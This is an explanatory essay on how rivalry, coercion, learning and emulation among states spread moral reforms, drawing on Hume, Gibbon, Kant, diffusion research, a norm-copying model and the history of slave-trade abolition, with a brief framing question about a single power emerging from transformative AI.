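# How Competition and Emulation among States Spread Moral Reforms, and Whether This Would Survive Transformative AI

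## What is the claim that rivalry among states improves their morals?

A moral reform is a change in law or practice that ends or reduces a way of treating people that most now judge wrong. The abolition of slavery is the best-known example, and votes for women is another. We can explain such reforms by the work of a country's own campaigners, churches, courts and parliaments, or by the influence of other countries. A government may give up a practice because a stronger state demands it, because rivals that have given it up are pulling ahead, or because a country it admires manages without it.

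The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in his essay *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742) that the English had come to see the "scandalous licentiousness" of their theatre by comparing it with the decency of the French one. In his account, the comparison was enough to change their view, without any treaty or threat.

The general claim is that when there are many independent states, neighbours can check a state's wrongs through their power, competition and example. If that is right, a world under a single government would lack this check, however good the government was at first. The claim dates from the eighteenth century, and the first writers to make it wrote about kings, armies and trade. It matters again because advanced artificial intelligence might one day give a single power a lead that no empire has held.

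### Terms and standards

A norm is a shared standard of how a state or a person ought to behave. Political scientists call it diffusion when the adoption or promotion of a policy in one state makes other states more likely to adopt it. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) proposes four explanations. Under coercion, a stronger actor uses threats, force or rewards to get a state to adopt the policy. Under competition, a state adopts it because it would otherwise lose trade, people, power or standing to its rivals. Under learning, results elsewhere change a government's beliefs about what the policy does. Under emulation, a government adopts the policy because respected or similar states have it, whatever its measured results.

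Simmons and colleagues drew up this list to explain the spread of free markets and democracy, so applying it to slavery or torture requires separate evidence. Hume and his contemporaries used "emulation" to mean the wish to equal or outdo a rival, which combines two items that the modern list separates, competition and emulation.

A hegemon is a state with far more power than any other in its region or in the world. A unipolar order is a world with one dominant state and many weaker independent ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the name singleton to a world order with one highest decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Unlike in a unipolar order, the weaker states in a singleton are no longer independent, and people inside it have no foreign country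 to flee to or compare with their own. Bostrom thought a singleton could arise from a decisive lead in AI, among other ways. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

Calling a change an improvement requires a moral standard, and standards differ. Hume praised French decency as an example to the English stage, and wrote that the French were learning from their neighbours that their own plays contained too much love and gallantry. Few readers today would count either change as moral progress. A fair test of the claim needs cases where the moral judgement is not in serious doubt, such as the wrongness of slavery and torture. An inquiry into rivalry can take these judgements as given and ask what part other states played when a government acted on them. Opinion on the death penalty is more divided, so its abolition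 is better evidence of how reforms spread than of whether moral improvements do.

### Why many states might restrain their rulers

Hume's own subject was learning, and he wanted to explain why some nations became more cultivated than others. He argued that nothing helps more than "a number of neighbouring and independent states, connected together by commerce and policy". He thought the wish to outdo one's neighbours was an obvious reason, but he put more weight on the limit that small territories set on a ruler's power.

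He argues that in a large state the ruler can oppress one province at a time because the rest of the country is too far away to notice. Even when every province is discontented, none knows what the others will do, and each is afraid to rise first. Subjects who never see their prince are also inclined to revere him, and a rich state can pay for the pomp that maintains their reverence. In a small state, the whole country soon hears of an act of oppression, and people know their ruler too well to be in awe of him.

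Strictly, this argument is about size, since a small state alone on an island would enjoy the same protection. Rivals are relevant because a continent with many states has smaller ones. According to AdamSmithWorks' *Institutional Competition and the Scottish Enlightenment*, Adam Ferguson, another Scottish philosopher, extended Hume's point from learning to political life in 1767.

The historian Edward Gibbon gave foreign states a more direct role. In *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West* (1781), he wrote that European rulers restrained one another through "the mutual influence of fear and shame". He also counted twelve kingdoms, three substantial republics and a variety of smaller states in Europe, and thought that with so many rulers there was a good chance that some would be able, even if others were fools. In the late Roman empire, by contrast, the happiness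 of a hundred million people had depended on one or two rulers, some of them children. A Liberty Fund essay (2026) traces Gibbon's early thinking about empire to Hume.

Gibbon explains this in an earlier chapter of the history. A modern tyrant who met no resistance at home would still have to consider the example of his equals, the censure of his own time, the advice of his allies and the designs of his enemies. His victims could cross the border, where they might find safety, a new career, freedom to complain and perhaps the means of revenge. The Roman empire, in Gibbon's phrase, was "a safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies. Beyond it lay ocean, desert, hostile tribes who spoke an unfamiliar language, and dependent kings eager to hand a fugitive back. Gibbon told of a Roman knight who set out for Parthia, the rival power to the east, in the reign of Tiberius. The knight got no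 further than the straits of Sicily, and Tiberius, though one of the most suspicious emperors, saw so little danger in the example that he did not punish him.

Gibbon believed that a single empire need not be cruel. He thought the human race was happiest between the death of Domitian and the accession of Commodus, roughly 96 to 180 AD, when Rome was at its greatest extent. But he complained that nothing secured this happiness, because the senate and the laws could not correct an emperor's vices. On this view, a divided Europe offered a remedy after things had gone wrong, though the best empire could still be better governed than the average kingdom.

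Immanuel Kant, the German philosopher, also feared a single ruler of the world. In a supplement to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that separate states, even with war always possible between them, are better than a universal monarchy formed when one power outgrows and absorbs the rest. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so such a monarchy would become a soulless despotism and eventually fall into anarchy. In the main text, however, he held that reason required a world republic. He settled for an alliance against war as the next best thing because states would not accept a world republic, and "reject in practice what is correct in theory". His warning was about a world state created by conquest or absorption, and about rule at a great distance, so it goes too far to read it, as people often do, as a rejection of world government.

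### Competition as a reason to grant freedom

Eleven years earlier, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant had set out the argument that comes closest to a mechanism for reform. He argued that states had become so entangled that none could neglect its own development without losing influence. If a government stops its citizens from seeking their welfare in their own way, they work and trade with less energy, which weakens commerce and with it the state's power against its rivals. Rulers who notice this will lift the restrictions one at a time and eventually allow general religious freedom. They don't need to become better people for this to happen, but Kant added that they must know their own interest.

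He left a second condition unstated. The pressure exists only as long as a state's strength depends on the willing effort of its citizens. A government that can draw its power from something else loses little power abroad when it loses their goodwill.

Gibbon applied similar reasoning to war. He argued that cannon and fortifications had made Europe safe from nomad armies, because any people that wanted to overrun it would have to master the same techniques, and "before they can conquer, they must cease to be barbarous". He cited Russia, where civil government had improved in proportion to military skill. This argument is weaker than Kant's, which gave a reason why freedom should make a state stronger. Gibbon offered only one country where military and civil improvement had arrived together, and a government may well import artillery without reforming its civil institutions.

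### Evidence against the claim in the same texts

Hume contrasted Europe with China, a vast empire with one language and one law, where the authority of a teacher such as Confucius spread easily across the country and nobody dared to dispute it. He thought this was one reason the sciences had advanced so slowly there. In a footnote, he addressed the objection that the Chinese seemed happy, rich and well governed. His explanation, which works against his own thesis, was that China had no neighbours to fear except the Tartars and so neglected its army. The troops were too weak to put down a general revolt, so the emperor kept his governors under general laws. Hume thought such a monarchy would perhaps be the best of all governments if it could defend itself against foreign enemies.

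The logic of Hume's footnote holds, although he knew China only from books and was guessing about causes. A ruler with dangerous neighbours needs a strong army, which he can also use against his own subjects. Foreign rivalry may therefore weaken one check on a government, the threat of revolt, while adding another.

Kant objected that the rulers of his day had no money for public education because they had already committed it all to future wars. He expected no moral order as long as states devoted their strength to this, because such an order would take long and patient work on the minds of citizens. He also distinguished being civilised from being moral, and thought his contemporaries were only civilised. By that standard, a reform that a government grants to keep up with its rivals is not yet moral progress. The definition of moral reform above is less demanding, because it depends on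 whether the treatment of people has changed and leaves aside the motives of rulers. Despite these objections to rivalry, Kant also worried that the vitality of mankind might fall asleep under a secure world peace.

*Perpetual Peace* also contains the fact that is hardest to reconcile with the claim. Kant wrote that Europe's trading states had treated America, the Spice Islands and the lands of black Africans as having no owners, because they counted the inhabitants as nothing. He called the sugar islands of the Caribbean the site of the "most refined and cruel slavery". He believed these colonies earned little and that their real use was to train sailors for Europe's war fleets. If he was right, rivalry among states helped keep slavery going.

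### "Reforms spread" and "better norms spread"

This argument often conflates two claims. The first is that reforms spread, meaning that a state becomes more likely to end a practice once other states have ended it or begun to press for its end. The second is that better norms spread, meaning that the norms that pass from state to state tend to be better than those they replace. The first can be true without the second, because coercion, competition, learning and emulation can all spread bad practices as well as good ones. Hume gave an example of this too. Peter the Great of Russia, who loved European arts, also admired the Turkish way of deciding lawsuits, in which judges gave summary verdicts without fixed forms or laws. Hume thought this practice was contrary to everything else the tsar was trying to do for his people.

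For better norms to spread, something has to separate them from worse ones. Hume believed that jealousy between nations did this for ideas. Other Europeans did not want to take their philosophy from France, so they examined Descartes's system closely and found its weak points. Newton's theory faced its most severe scrutiny outside England. Hume thought that only "nature and reason", or something that closely resembles them, could get past so many unfriendly critics. But these examples come from science, where a foreign critic can repeat an observation. Critics can't test a moral practice this way, and they may share the prejudice behind it. In 1742 Britain, France, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands were independent, closely connected by trade and jealous of one another, yet all five held slaves in their colonies.

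The flight of subjects, on which Gibbon relied, is tied more directly to suffering, because people leave places where they are badly off. It helps those who can leave, such as a persecuted nobleman, but most field hands on Caribbean plantations could not. The shame Gibbon expected rulers to feel is also limited, because it depends on what their peers find shameful. The competition Kant described rewards a state for freeing people whose enterprise makes it strong, but gives it no reason to free those whose forced labour strengthens it just as much.

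The two claims also need different evidence. Showing that reforms spread requires the dates when states adopted them and a way to distinguish foreign influence from causes that affected many states at once. Showing that better norms spread also requires finding out how often governments copied their neighbours' harmful practices when they could have.

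## How does one state's reform lead another to adopt it?

One government may follow another's reform because of coercion, competition, learning or emulation, and adoption dates alone don't show which. These mechanisms work differently, so we would expect each to produce a different order of adoption and a different set of followers. They also fail in different ways, which limits how far anyone can rely on them to spread moral reforms.

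### Coercion

Coercion starts when a strong state wants a weaker one to change. The strong state often uses conditionality, which means making membership, aid or trade depend on a stated reform. The weaker government then compares what it would lose by reforming with what it would expect to lose by refusing. Suppose it would lose 5 units of support from the people who profit from a practice if it gave that practice up, and 20 units if it were punished for refusing. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the strong state will carry out the threat, its expected loss from refusing is 10, so it gives way. If it thinks the chance is 20%, the expected loss is only 4, so it holds out.

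If a reform spreads by coercion, states adopt it because another actor demands it, and the states most dependent on that actor should adopt first, whatever their neighbours do. Simmons and colleagues ask anyone who alleges coercion to name the actor, show that it wanted the policy, and trace how it applied pressure. For example, if the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, coerced states into a reform, the adopters should be the states that most needed its loans.

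A large country can also change a small one's choices without demanding anything. When the United States and Canada formed a free-trade area, staying outside became less attractive for Mexico, which then liberalised its own trade. Simmons and colleagues count this as a softer form of coercion, although the large country may not have intended it.

*Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi 2012), a review of research on how policies spread, reports mixed evidence on conditionality. Sarah Brooks found no relationship between World Bank lending and pension reform in Latin America, the richer economies and the post-communist countries. This may be partly because lenders concentrate on the most reluctant governments, where they have least success. Conditions for joining the European Union worked better. Walter Mattli and Thomas Plümper estimated that the prospect of membership explained about 40 per cent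 of the variation in the quality of regulation among countries leaving communism. This strategy worked less well after the enlargement of 2004, mainly because compliance, especially on minority rights, was too politically damaging at home for governments in countries with ethnic conflicts, such as Serbia and Turkey.

A government that appears coerced may have welcomed the outside demand, because it wanted an unpopular reform and someone else to take the blame. Gilardi would prefer to exclude conditionality from the definition of diffusion, since the pressure comes from above and the follower is not responding to the choices of its equals. A government that adopts a moral reform under threat may not have changed its mind about the practice, in which case it has little reason to keep the reform if the threat goes away.

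### Competition

Competition can spread a reform without anyone demanding it. Simmons and colleagues describe a group of rival governments that all regulate business heavily. Investors have nowhere better to go, so the arrangement is stable. Then one government loosens its rules, for whatever reason, and investment and export orders start to move towards it. The others follow because they fear losing more. The new policy doesn't have to be better for business, as long as investors and buyers believe it is.

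This account assumes that the policy affects trade or investment fairly soon and that governments know who their rivals are. It therefore predicts that states will follow their economic equals more than the great powers. The spread of bilateral investment treaties, which give foreign investors legal protection, fits the prediction. Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons found that developing countries were much more likely to sign one after their closest competitors had. In Gilardi's example, a country that sells mainly coffee to Europe becomes more likely to sign when other countries that sell coffee to Europe have signed, but not when exporters of steel to North America have.

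Kant makes the same kind of argument for religious freedom, with military and commercial power in place of investment. His argument is harder to apply because a ruler might need a generation to notice that tolerance had strengthened a rival, and governments rarely give up a favoured policy for a gain that distant.

Competition can also work against reform. Even if all governments would prefer higher company taxes, rates may fall everywhere because each government can attract investment by setting its rate slightly below the others. A reform that raises the cost of labour faces the same problem, because the first state to stop using forced workers may lose orders to states that still use them.

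Trade can also raise standards when an important customer insists on higher ones. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's emissions rules, which required manufacturers to build cleaner cars if they wanted to sell there. Once foreign producers have paid to meet such a standard, they benefit if their own country adopts it, because their local competitors must then meet it too. Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash found a similar pattern in labour rights, which is about as close as this research comes to a moral reform. Countries that traded heavily with partners where workers had strong legal protection tended to strengthen their own protections. The effect was larger for the laws than for their enforcement.

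How a state responds to these pressures depends partly on its domestic politics. Researchers in the 1990s did not find the general race to the bottom in taxes and social protection that they had expected mobile capital to force. Geoffrey Garrett found that governments in very open economies spent more where the left and the unions were strong, while the strength of the left made little difference in closed economies.

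### Learning

A government can learn from a neighbour's reform only if it can see the result. When it is unsure what would happen if it gave up a practice, seeing what happens after a neighbour does so changes its estimate. The neighbour's reform gives the government evidence about what it would gain or lose by following, but does not change those gains and losses.

Economists describe this with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in. Imagine a government that flogs its soldiers. Its ministers would like to stop, but fear for discipline, and put the chance that abolition is safe at 30 per cent. Two neighbours then abolish flogging. If abolition is safe, each neighbour's army has an 80 per cent chance of staying orderly over the next few years, since armies sometimes break down for other reasons. If abolition is harmful, the chance is 40 per cent. The rule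 is:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if safe ÷ chance of the result if harmful)

The ministers start with odds of 30 to 70 that abolition is safe. An orderly army is twice as likely if abolition is safe as if it is harmful, so the first neighbour's good result raises the odds to 60 to 70, a probability of 46 per cent, and the second neighbour's raises them to 120 to 70, or 63 per cent. If the ministers will act once they think abolition is more likely safe than not, they will act only after the second result. A mutiny in the second army would have had more effect than another good result. It is three times as likely if abolition is harmful, so the probability would have fallen from 46 to 22 per cent, below the initial 30.

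If states learn from each other's reforms, they should wait for the results before adopting one, and sceptics should wait longer. Ministers who at first saw a 5 per cent chance that abolition was safe would need to see five armies in a row stay orderly after it before they thought it more likely safe than not. Successful reforms should also spread faster than failed ones, particularly among states that resemble each other.

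The calculation treats the two neighbours as separate pieces of evidence. If both had small armies and were at peace, the second result mostly repeats the first and should carry less weight. The error is worse when ministers know only that two neighbours have abolished flogging, not what happened afterwards, and the second neighbour was copying the first. Economists call this herd behaviour. Simmons and colleagues warn that Bayesian learning does not guarantee that governments will arrive at the truth.

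Real governments also take shortcuts. Kurt Weyland's research on Latin America, which Gilardi summarises, found that Chile's bold privatisation of pensions in 1981 had far more influence than a single case deserved. Savings in Chile rose sharply and other governments credited the reform, although most of the rise had other causes. Chang Kil Lee and David Strang found that governments in richer countries responded to evidence that cutting public employment helped the economy, but largely ignored evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth.

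A reform can be more persuasive when an unlikely state adopts it first. Nathan Jensen and René Lindstädt found that rich countries were more likely to cut corporate taxes after left-wing governments abroad had done so, presumably because observers could not attribute those cuts to ideology. By the same reasoning, a state known to profit from a practice provides better evidence by giving it up than a state that never had much use for it.

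In the flogging example, the ministers learned something about discipline, but not whether flogging is wrong. Simmons and colleagues distinguish learning about means from learning about ends, and cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's view that most learning in foreign policy is about means. Leaders reconsider their basic assumptions only after repeated failures. Learning about means can therefore help a reform when a government already dislikes a practice but is afraid to end it. It does little when the government sees nothing wrong with the practice.

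### Emulation

States can emulate a reform without evidence that it works. Simmons and colleagues take this idea from sociologists, who argue that policymakers believe they can identify the best practice but often can't be sure whether one policy works better than another, so they rely on theory, rhetoric and the example of states they regard as leaders or peers. Once respected states have dropped a practice, it starts to look backward, and a government that wants to be recognized as modern has a reason to drop it too.

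Experts and campaigners often carry the new view across borders. For example, Latin American economists who trained at the University of Chicago took free-market ideas home. But their governments may already have favoured those ideas and sent the economists to Chicago for that reason, in which case the economists didn't change their governments' minds.

If states emulate one another, they should follow others that share their language, religion or history, and should adopt policies whether or not they suit local conditions. John Meyer and colleagues found that all countries expanded mass schooling between 1950 and 1970, regardless of ideology, political system or level of development. Adoption should also speed up as a norm gains adherents, as it did with votes for women.

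Some of this imitation is calculated. Gilardi describes Susan Hyde's explanation of why governments invite foreign observers to monitor their elections. The first governments to do so were sincerely committed to democracy and wanted to prove it, partly because proof brought aid and investment. Once enough of them had invited observers, a government that refused was in effect admitting that it meant to cheat. Even governments that did mean to cheat then began inviting observers and accepted the risk of a bad report. By 2006 observers monitored over 80 per cent of elections outside the established democracies.

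When this process fails, it is usually because states adopt a reform on paper without carrying it out. David Strang and Patricia Chang found that many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but welfare spending then rose only in the developed ones. Simmons and colleagues note that some of these countries lacked the money to comply, so they don't see this simply as bad faith.

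### Copying the successful: a model

Learning and emulation overlap when people copy someone who is doing well without knowing which of that person's habits is responsible. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) uses this kind of copying to explain why norms that benefit a whole group are so common. Existing theory could explain why such a norm survives once everyone in the group follows it, but not how it spreads when it is still rare. The paper shows that these norms may spread because people are divided into groups that can observe each other.

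*Boyd and Richerson's group selection* (Collins, 2012) describes an earlier paper in which Boyd and Richerson used drinking as an example. In their example, some people drink too much because they care too little about the future. Where most people disapprove of drinking, the disapproval restrains them and the group is better off. But puritans and tolerant people annoy each other, so an isolated group tends to settle on one attitude and keep it, whether or not it is the better one.

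The Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 5*, a course script based on the 2002 paper, contains a simple version of the paper's model with equations. People meet at random within their group, and each follows either a better norm or a worse one. The table gives a person's payoff from one meeting.

| | Partner follows the better norm | Partner follows the worse norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows the better norm** | 1 + δ + g | 1 − h |
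| **Person follows the worse norm** | 1 + g | 1 |

Here g is the benefit that a follower of the better norm gives to everyone they meet. The extra gain when two followers of the better norm meet is δ, and h is the cost of following it with a partner who doesn't. If p is the share of the group that follows the better norm, the average payoffs are:

V(better) = p(1 + δ + g) + (1 − p)(1 − h)

V(worse) = p(1 + g) + (1 − p)

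The better norm pays more when pδ is greater than (1 − p)h, which is true when p is above the threshold

p* = h / (δ + h)

With δ = 1, g = 1 and h = 0.5, the threshold is one third. When people copy their more successful neighbours, a group above the threshold moves to the better norm, where everyone gets 3, and a group below it moves to the worse norm, where everyone gets 1. Each norm sustains itself once it is common, and a reformer who arrives alone in a group with the worse norm gets only 0.5.

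The threshold does not depend on the benefit g. Followers of both norms receive g equally, so within a single group it gives nobody a reason to switch. A norm could make the whole group much better off and still die out because too few people followed it at first.

Now add a second group. In each round a person looks at someone else and may copy them, with a probability that depends on the difference in their payoffs:

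P(copy) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(other's payoff − own payoff)])

Someone in the poor group who looks at a neighbour in the same group sees little reason to change. But someone with a payoff of 1 who looks across the border at a person with a payoff of 3 has an 88 per cent chance of copying them. In the script's simulation, 60 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second start with the better norm. When nobody looks across the border, the norm takes over the first group and dies out in the second. It still fails in the second group when 1 per cent of observations cross the border. At 2 per cent, it fluctuates for a while and then takes over the second group too.

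The equations show why such a small change matters. Converts in the poor group do badly at first and tend to drift back to the worse norm. When a sixth of the group has converted, this drift amounts to about 1.7 per cent of the group per round. For the better norm to keep spreading, new converts who have looked abroad must outnumber those who drift back. With these payoffs, they do once slightly more than 2 per cent of observations cross the border. Once more than a third of the group has converted, the rest will follow even without observing the other group.

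The shared benefit g matters again when there are two groups, because it makes the first group richer and so more attractive to copy. Its effect in this version is modest, since the probability of copying can't exceed one. Without g, the necessary share of observations across the border would rise from about 2.3 to 2.8 per cent. Still, this effect is the clearest theoretical support for the claim that a divided world can favour better norms, because a benefit that everyone in a group shares can influence imitation only if there is another group to compare it with.

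For the better norm to spread, at least one group must already have passed the threshold, and enough people elsewhere must observe that group. The number of observers required rises with p*. These observers must also be able to see both the norm and its payoff. The script gives the example of cargo cults, in which Pacific islanders built wooden control towers after the Second World War, hoping to obtain the wealth of the American soldiers they had watched. The islanders copied what they could see, but the control towers were not the source of the wealth.

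The model is also hard to apply to moral reform because its equations give everyone in a group the same prospects, whereas people in a slave society have different ones. A planter who looks abroad compares himself with other planters, so a practice that enriches masters and ruins slaves will look successful to him. In addition, the model is about many people who copy one another over many rounds, but there are only about 200 states, and governments seldom choose at random which others to observe.

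Boyd and Richerson called the copying of successful groups group selection, but Collins objects that a norm which spreads inside its new group must also benefit individuals there. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* likewise treats such copying as a matter of individual decisions, unlike conquest, where one group displaces another. This helps the argument about states, because better norms can then spread without the defeat or collapse of the societies that lack them.

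### How researchers test for diffusion

At an anthropology conference in 1889, the statistician Francis Galton heard a paper that compared marriage and descent customs across many peoples, and asked how far the cases were independent. Some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make those customs "duplicate copies of the same original". Scholars have since called this basic difficulty Galton's problem.

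Similar states may act alike without influencing each other. Students of diffusion therefore have to avoid mistaking independent action for copying, the reverse of Galton's worry that copying might pass for independent invention. In a draft of their article, Simmons and colleagues compared this to a sudden shower, when everyone in the street puts up an umbrella at about the same moment without copying anyone. A fall in world prices or the end of a war can have the same effect on governments. Even the S-shaped curve that people associate with diffusion, in which a few early adopters are followed by a rush and then a levelling off, would appear if each state responded separately to the same slow change and most had similar thresholds for acting.

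Researchers often use event-history models to separate the two. Such a model follows each state year by year until it adopts a reform, and estimates the rate of adoption among those that have not yet done so. A common form is:

rate for state i in year t = baseline(t) × exp[β·x(i, t) + ρ·Σ w(i, j)·y(j, t − 1)]

The term x stands for conditions inside the state, such as income or the party in power. The sum stands for the choices of other states. In it, y is 1 if state j had adopted the reform by the year before and 0 if it had not, and w is the weight of state j for state i. If the weights add up to one, the sum is the share of a state's relevant peers that have adopted. Suppose ρ is 1.4 and a state has a 2 per cent chance of adopting in a given year when none of its peers has adopted. That chance rises to about 4 per cent when half of them have adopted and about 8 per cent when all have.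 If governments decide independently, ρ should be zero.

Researchers choose the weights to match the mechanism they suspect, giving weight to states that sell the same goods to the same customers if they suspect competition, or to states with the same religion or language if they suspect emulation. The same weighted average, known as a spatial lag, can also be used in ordinary regressions on policies that governments can tighten or loosen repeatedly.

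Beth Simmons and Zachary Elkins used this approach in a 2004 study that many later researchers took as a model. They examined restrictions on payments for trade, restrictions on capital flows, and exchange-rate regimes in 182 countries, covering moves towards both restriction and liberalisation. For each country they calculated the average policy of several groups of other countries, including its competitors for capital, its competitors in trade, countries with the same dominant religion and fast-growing countries. Gilardi reports that, after they controlled for economic and political conditions and outside political pressure, policy changes among competitors for capital, countries of the same religion and fast-growing countries each significantly raised the likelihood of a similar change.

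These results match competition, emulation and learning less closely than they seem to, because countries that share a religion often also share a region, a colonial past and trading partners. The study is still good evidence that governments watch one another, at least where money is concerned.

A positive ρ may also reflect a factor the researcher left out. Researchers usually guard against this by giving each country and each year its own baseline, which removes lasting differences between countries and shocks that affect all of them equally. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer have argued that this does not fully solve the problem. Baselines do not capture differences in how fast countries change, and a shock that strikes only one region can still look like influence among its states. States also choose their partners, often ones that already resemble them.

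Telling the channels apart is harder still. Gilardi points out that different scholars have measured norms, learning and competition with nearly the same number, the share or average of other countries' policies. Indirect tests can help. He and two colleagues reasoned that if emulation drives a reform, evidence about its results should matter less as the norm grows stronger. But when they studied hospital financing in rich countries, they found that results mattered more over time. Craig Volden compared pairs of American states, treating one as a possible model and the other as a possible imitator. He found that states were more likely to imitate children's health insurance programmes that had reduced the number of uninsured poor children.

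Occasionally the text of a law proves that one state copied another. Venezuela's law blacklisting tax havens mentioned the wishes of the Mexican legislature and the need to respect the Mexican constitution. The drafters had copied Mexico's list without removing Venezuela from it, so Venezuela blacklisted itself.

Gilardi concluded that researchers have shown beyond much doubt that decisions in one country depend on decisions in others, but have no conclusive evidence of which channel is responsible. He doubted that more refined statistics on the same data would help, and called for closer study of how governments reach their decisions and for research designs closer to experiments. In the book version of their introduction, Simmons and colleagues accepted that the channels sometimes mix in practice, so more than one may be responsible for many reforms. On the size of the influence, Peter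 Leeson and Andrea Dean found that a country's level of democracy does respond to its neighbours', but only slightly.

### When the channels favour better norms

*Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms* argues that copying the successful can spread any norm people wish to copy, whether or not it benefits the group. The channels favour better norms only if three conditions hold.

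A reform's results must be visible to other states if they are to copy it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of rival gangs of lobstermen, who can see a radio antenna on a boat and copy it but may never copy a good system of bookkeeping, because they can't see it. The benefits of moral reforms are often hard to see too, because they go mainly to prisoners, field hands or soldiers whom foreign ministers never meet, while the costs fall on people who complain loudly. A public law is easier to observe than the treatment it is supposed to change, which may be one reason why laws spread further than practices.

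The reforming state must also be successful or admired. The reform need not have caused its success, since people who copy a rich or admired society rarely know what made it so. But if the richest state in a region keeps the bad practice, copying that state favours the practice. Whether reform and success occur together depends partly on luck, and partly on whether treating people decently makes a state stronger, as Kant thought.

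Finally, the follower must be able to change. A government can want to follow a neighbour but depend on the votes or taxes of people who would lose by the reform, or lack the money to carry it out. The model represents this obstacle as h, the disadvantage of being early. Outside help can reduce h, for example by compensating the losers. With the numbers used above, cutting h from 0.5 to 0.1 would lower the threshold from a third of the group to about a tenth.

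## How did the abolition of slavery spread from state to state?

Most slaveholding states abolished slavery in two stages. They first banned the slave trade, which brought in new captives, and years or decades later they freed the people already enslaved. Foreign navies could interfere with the Atlantic slave trade because it crossed the open sea, but slavery itself was much harder for outsiders to interfere with because each state's own laws protected it.

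### The first bans

Denmark was the first slave-trading state in Europe to ban the trade, by a royal decree of March 1792 that took effect at the start of 1803. Morgan (2010), in *Ending the Slave Trade*, attributes the decision mainly to self-interest. The trade was a small part of the Danish economy, and the forts on the African coast were expensive to maintain. The government was also convinced that Britain and France would soon abolish their trades and then press smaller nations to do the same, and it wanted to avoid a clash at sea. Ernst Schimmelmann, the finance minister who promoted the ban, was himself the largest slave owner in the Danish West Indies. He claimed that he rarely had to buy new captives, because births on his estates nearly made up for deaths.

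Denmark was anticipating coercion that nobody had yet threatened, and its forecast was wrong about the timing. Neither Britain nor France had a ban when the Danish one took effect. The British House of Commons voted for gradual abolition in 1792, but the House of Lords did not agree, and British ships carried slaves for another fifteen years. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802.

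The United States banned the import of enslaved people in March 1807, three weeks before the British Parliament passed its own act. The enslaved population was growing without imports, and most Southern planters favoured a ban. Foreign pressure had little influence on the decision.

The British campaign began with petitions, including 519 in 1791–92 that carried about 390,000 signatures. After revolutionary France freed its slaves, British conservatives associated abolition with revolution, and bills failed repeatedly between 1795 and 1805. Napoleon's restoration of slavery helped to reverse this, because abolitionists could then present their cause as proof that Britain was morally superior to France. A foreign example can therefore also hinder a reform, if the first state to adopt it is an enemy.

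Both sides of the British debate appealed to competition with France. In 1806 Parliament banned British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies and captured islands, on the ground that this trade strengthened Britain's rivals. Morgan estimates that the banned trade was about three quarters of all British slaving, and thinks the appeal to wartime interest made the full ban of 1807 possible. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call the same appeal a pretence that fooled nobody. They cite the prime minister, Lord Grenville. When accused of disguising abolition, he said he would be glad of the abolition, if not of the disguise.

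In either case, Britain gave up the slave trade when it had little to fear from France, its main competitor. The French navy was at its smallest in 1807. Haiti, once France's richest colony, had won independence in 1804 after a slave revolt, so France was less able to take over the trade Britain abandoned. The reform passed when rivalry had eased, whereas Kant expected rivalry to push rulers towards freedom.

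Parliament left slavery itself in place until 1833, when it passed an act to free more than 800,000 people and voted their owners £20 million in compensation. Electoral reform in 1832 had given the vote to many Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England who were the core of the anti-slavery movement. Petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures followed that reform. The act first made the freed people work as unpaid "apprentices" for their former owners, and a new wave of petitions ended that arrangement in 1838.

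Revolts by enslaved people also helped bring about abolition. Ablan (2024) found that members of Parliament were more likely to support abolition if their constituents owned slaves in colonies where revolts had broken out. The revolts had reduced the value of these investments, which made compensation more attractive to the owners. Ablan estimates that this effect accounted for 37 to 43 votes.

### Why other states did not follow

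British abolitionists had expected Britain's example alone to persuade other states to give up the slave trade. Sweden and the Netherlands did so in 1814 and 1815, but ships still carried an average of 525,000 captives per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850.

Britain's competitors had good reason to keep buying slaves. In the 35 years after Britain banned the slave trade, sugar production fell by nearly 25 per cent in the British West Indies and rose by more than 210 per cent in rival slave economies. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850. People copy neighbours who are doing well, and planters in Cuba and Brazil could see that Britain's sugar colonies were doing badly.

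Governments were more willing to condemn the slave trade than to let anyone stop it. At the Congress of Vienna, the peace conference after the Napoleonic wars, Britain obtained only a non-binding declaration against the trade. In 1817 a British court ruled, in the case of a ship called *Le Louis*, that the navy had no right to search foreign vessels in peacetime. The judge held that Britain could not free Africa by "trampling on the independence of other states". Gibbon had valued the independence of states because it protected the victims of tyrants, but in this case it protected slave traders.

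Britain therefore had to obtain permission by treaty from one government at a time. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) describes how these treaties worked. Each gave British warships the right to stop and search ships under the other country's flag. A mixed court, with a judge from each country, decided whether to condemn a captured ship. Stronger treaties also let the courts condemn a ship that was fitted out for slaving but had no captives on board.

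The system had gaps. Portugal at first allowed searches only north of the equator, although much of the trade to Brazil was further south. The United States refused to allow searches at all, so slavers could raise the American flag to avoid being searched. In the late 1830s the patrols stopped only about a tenth of the traffic, and even a captured crew might go free if the Brazilian judge heard the case.

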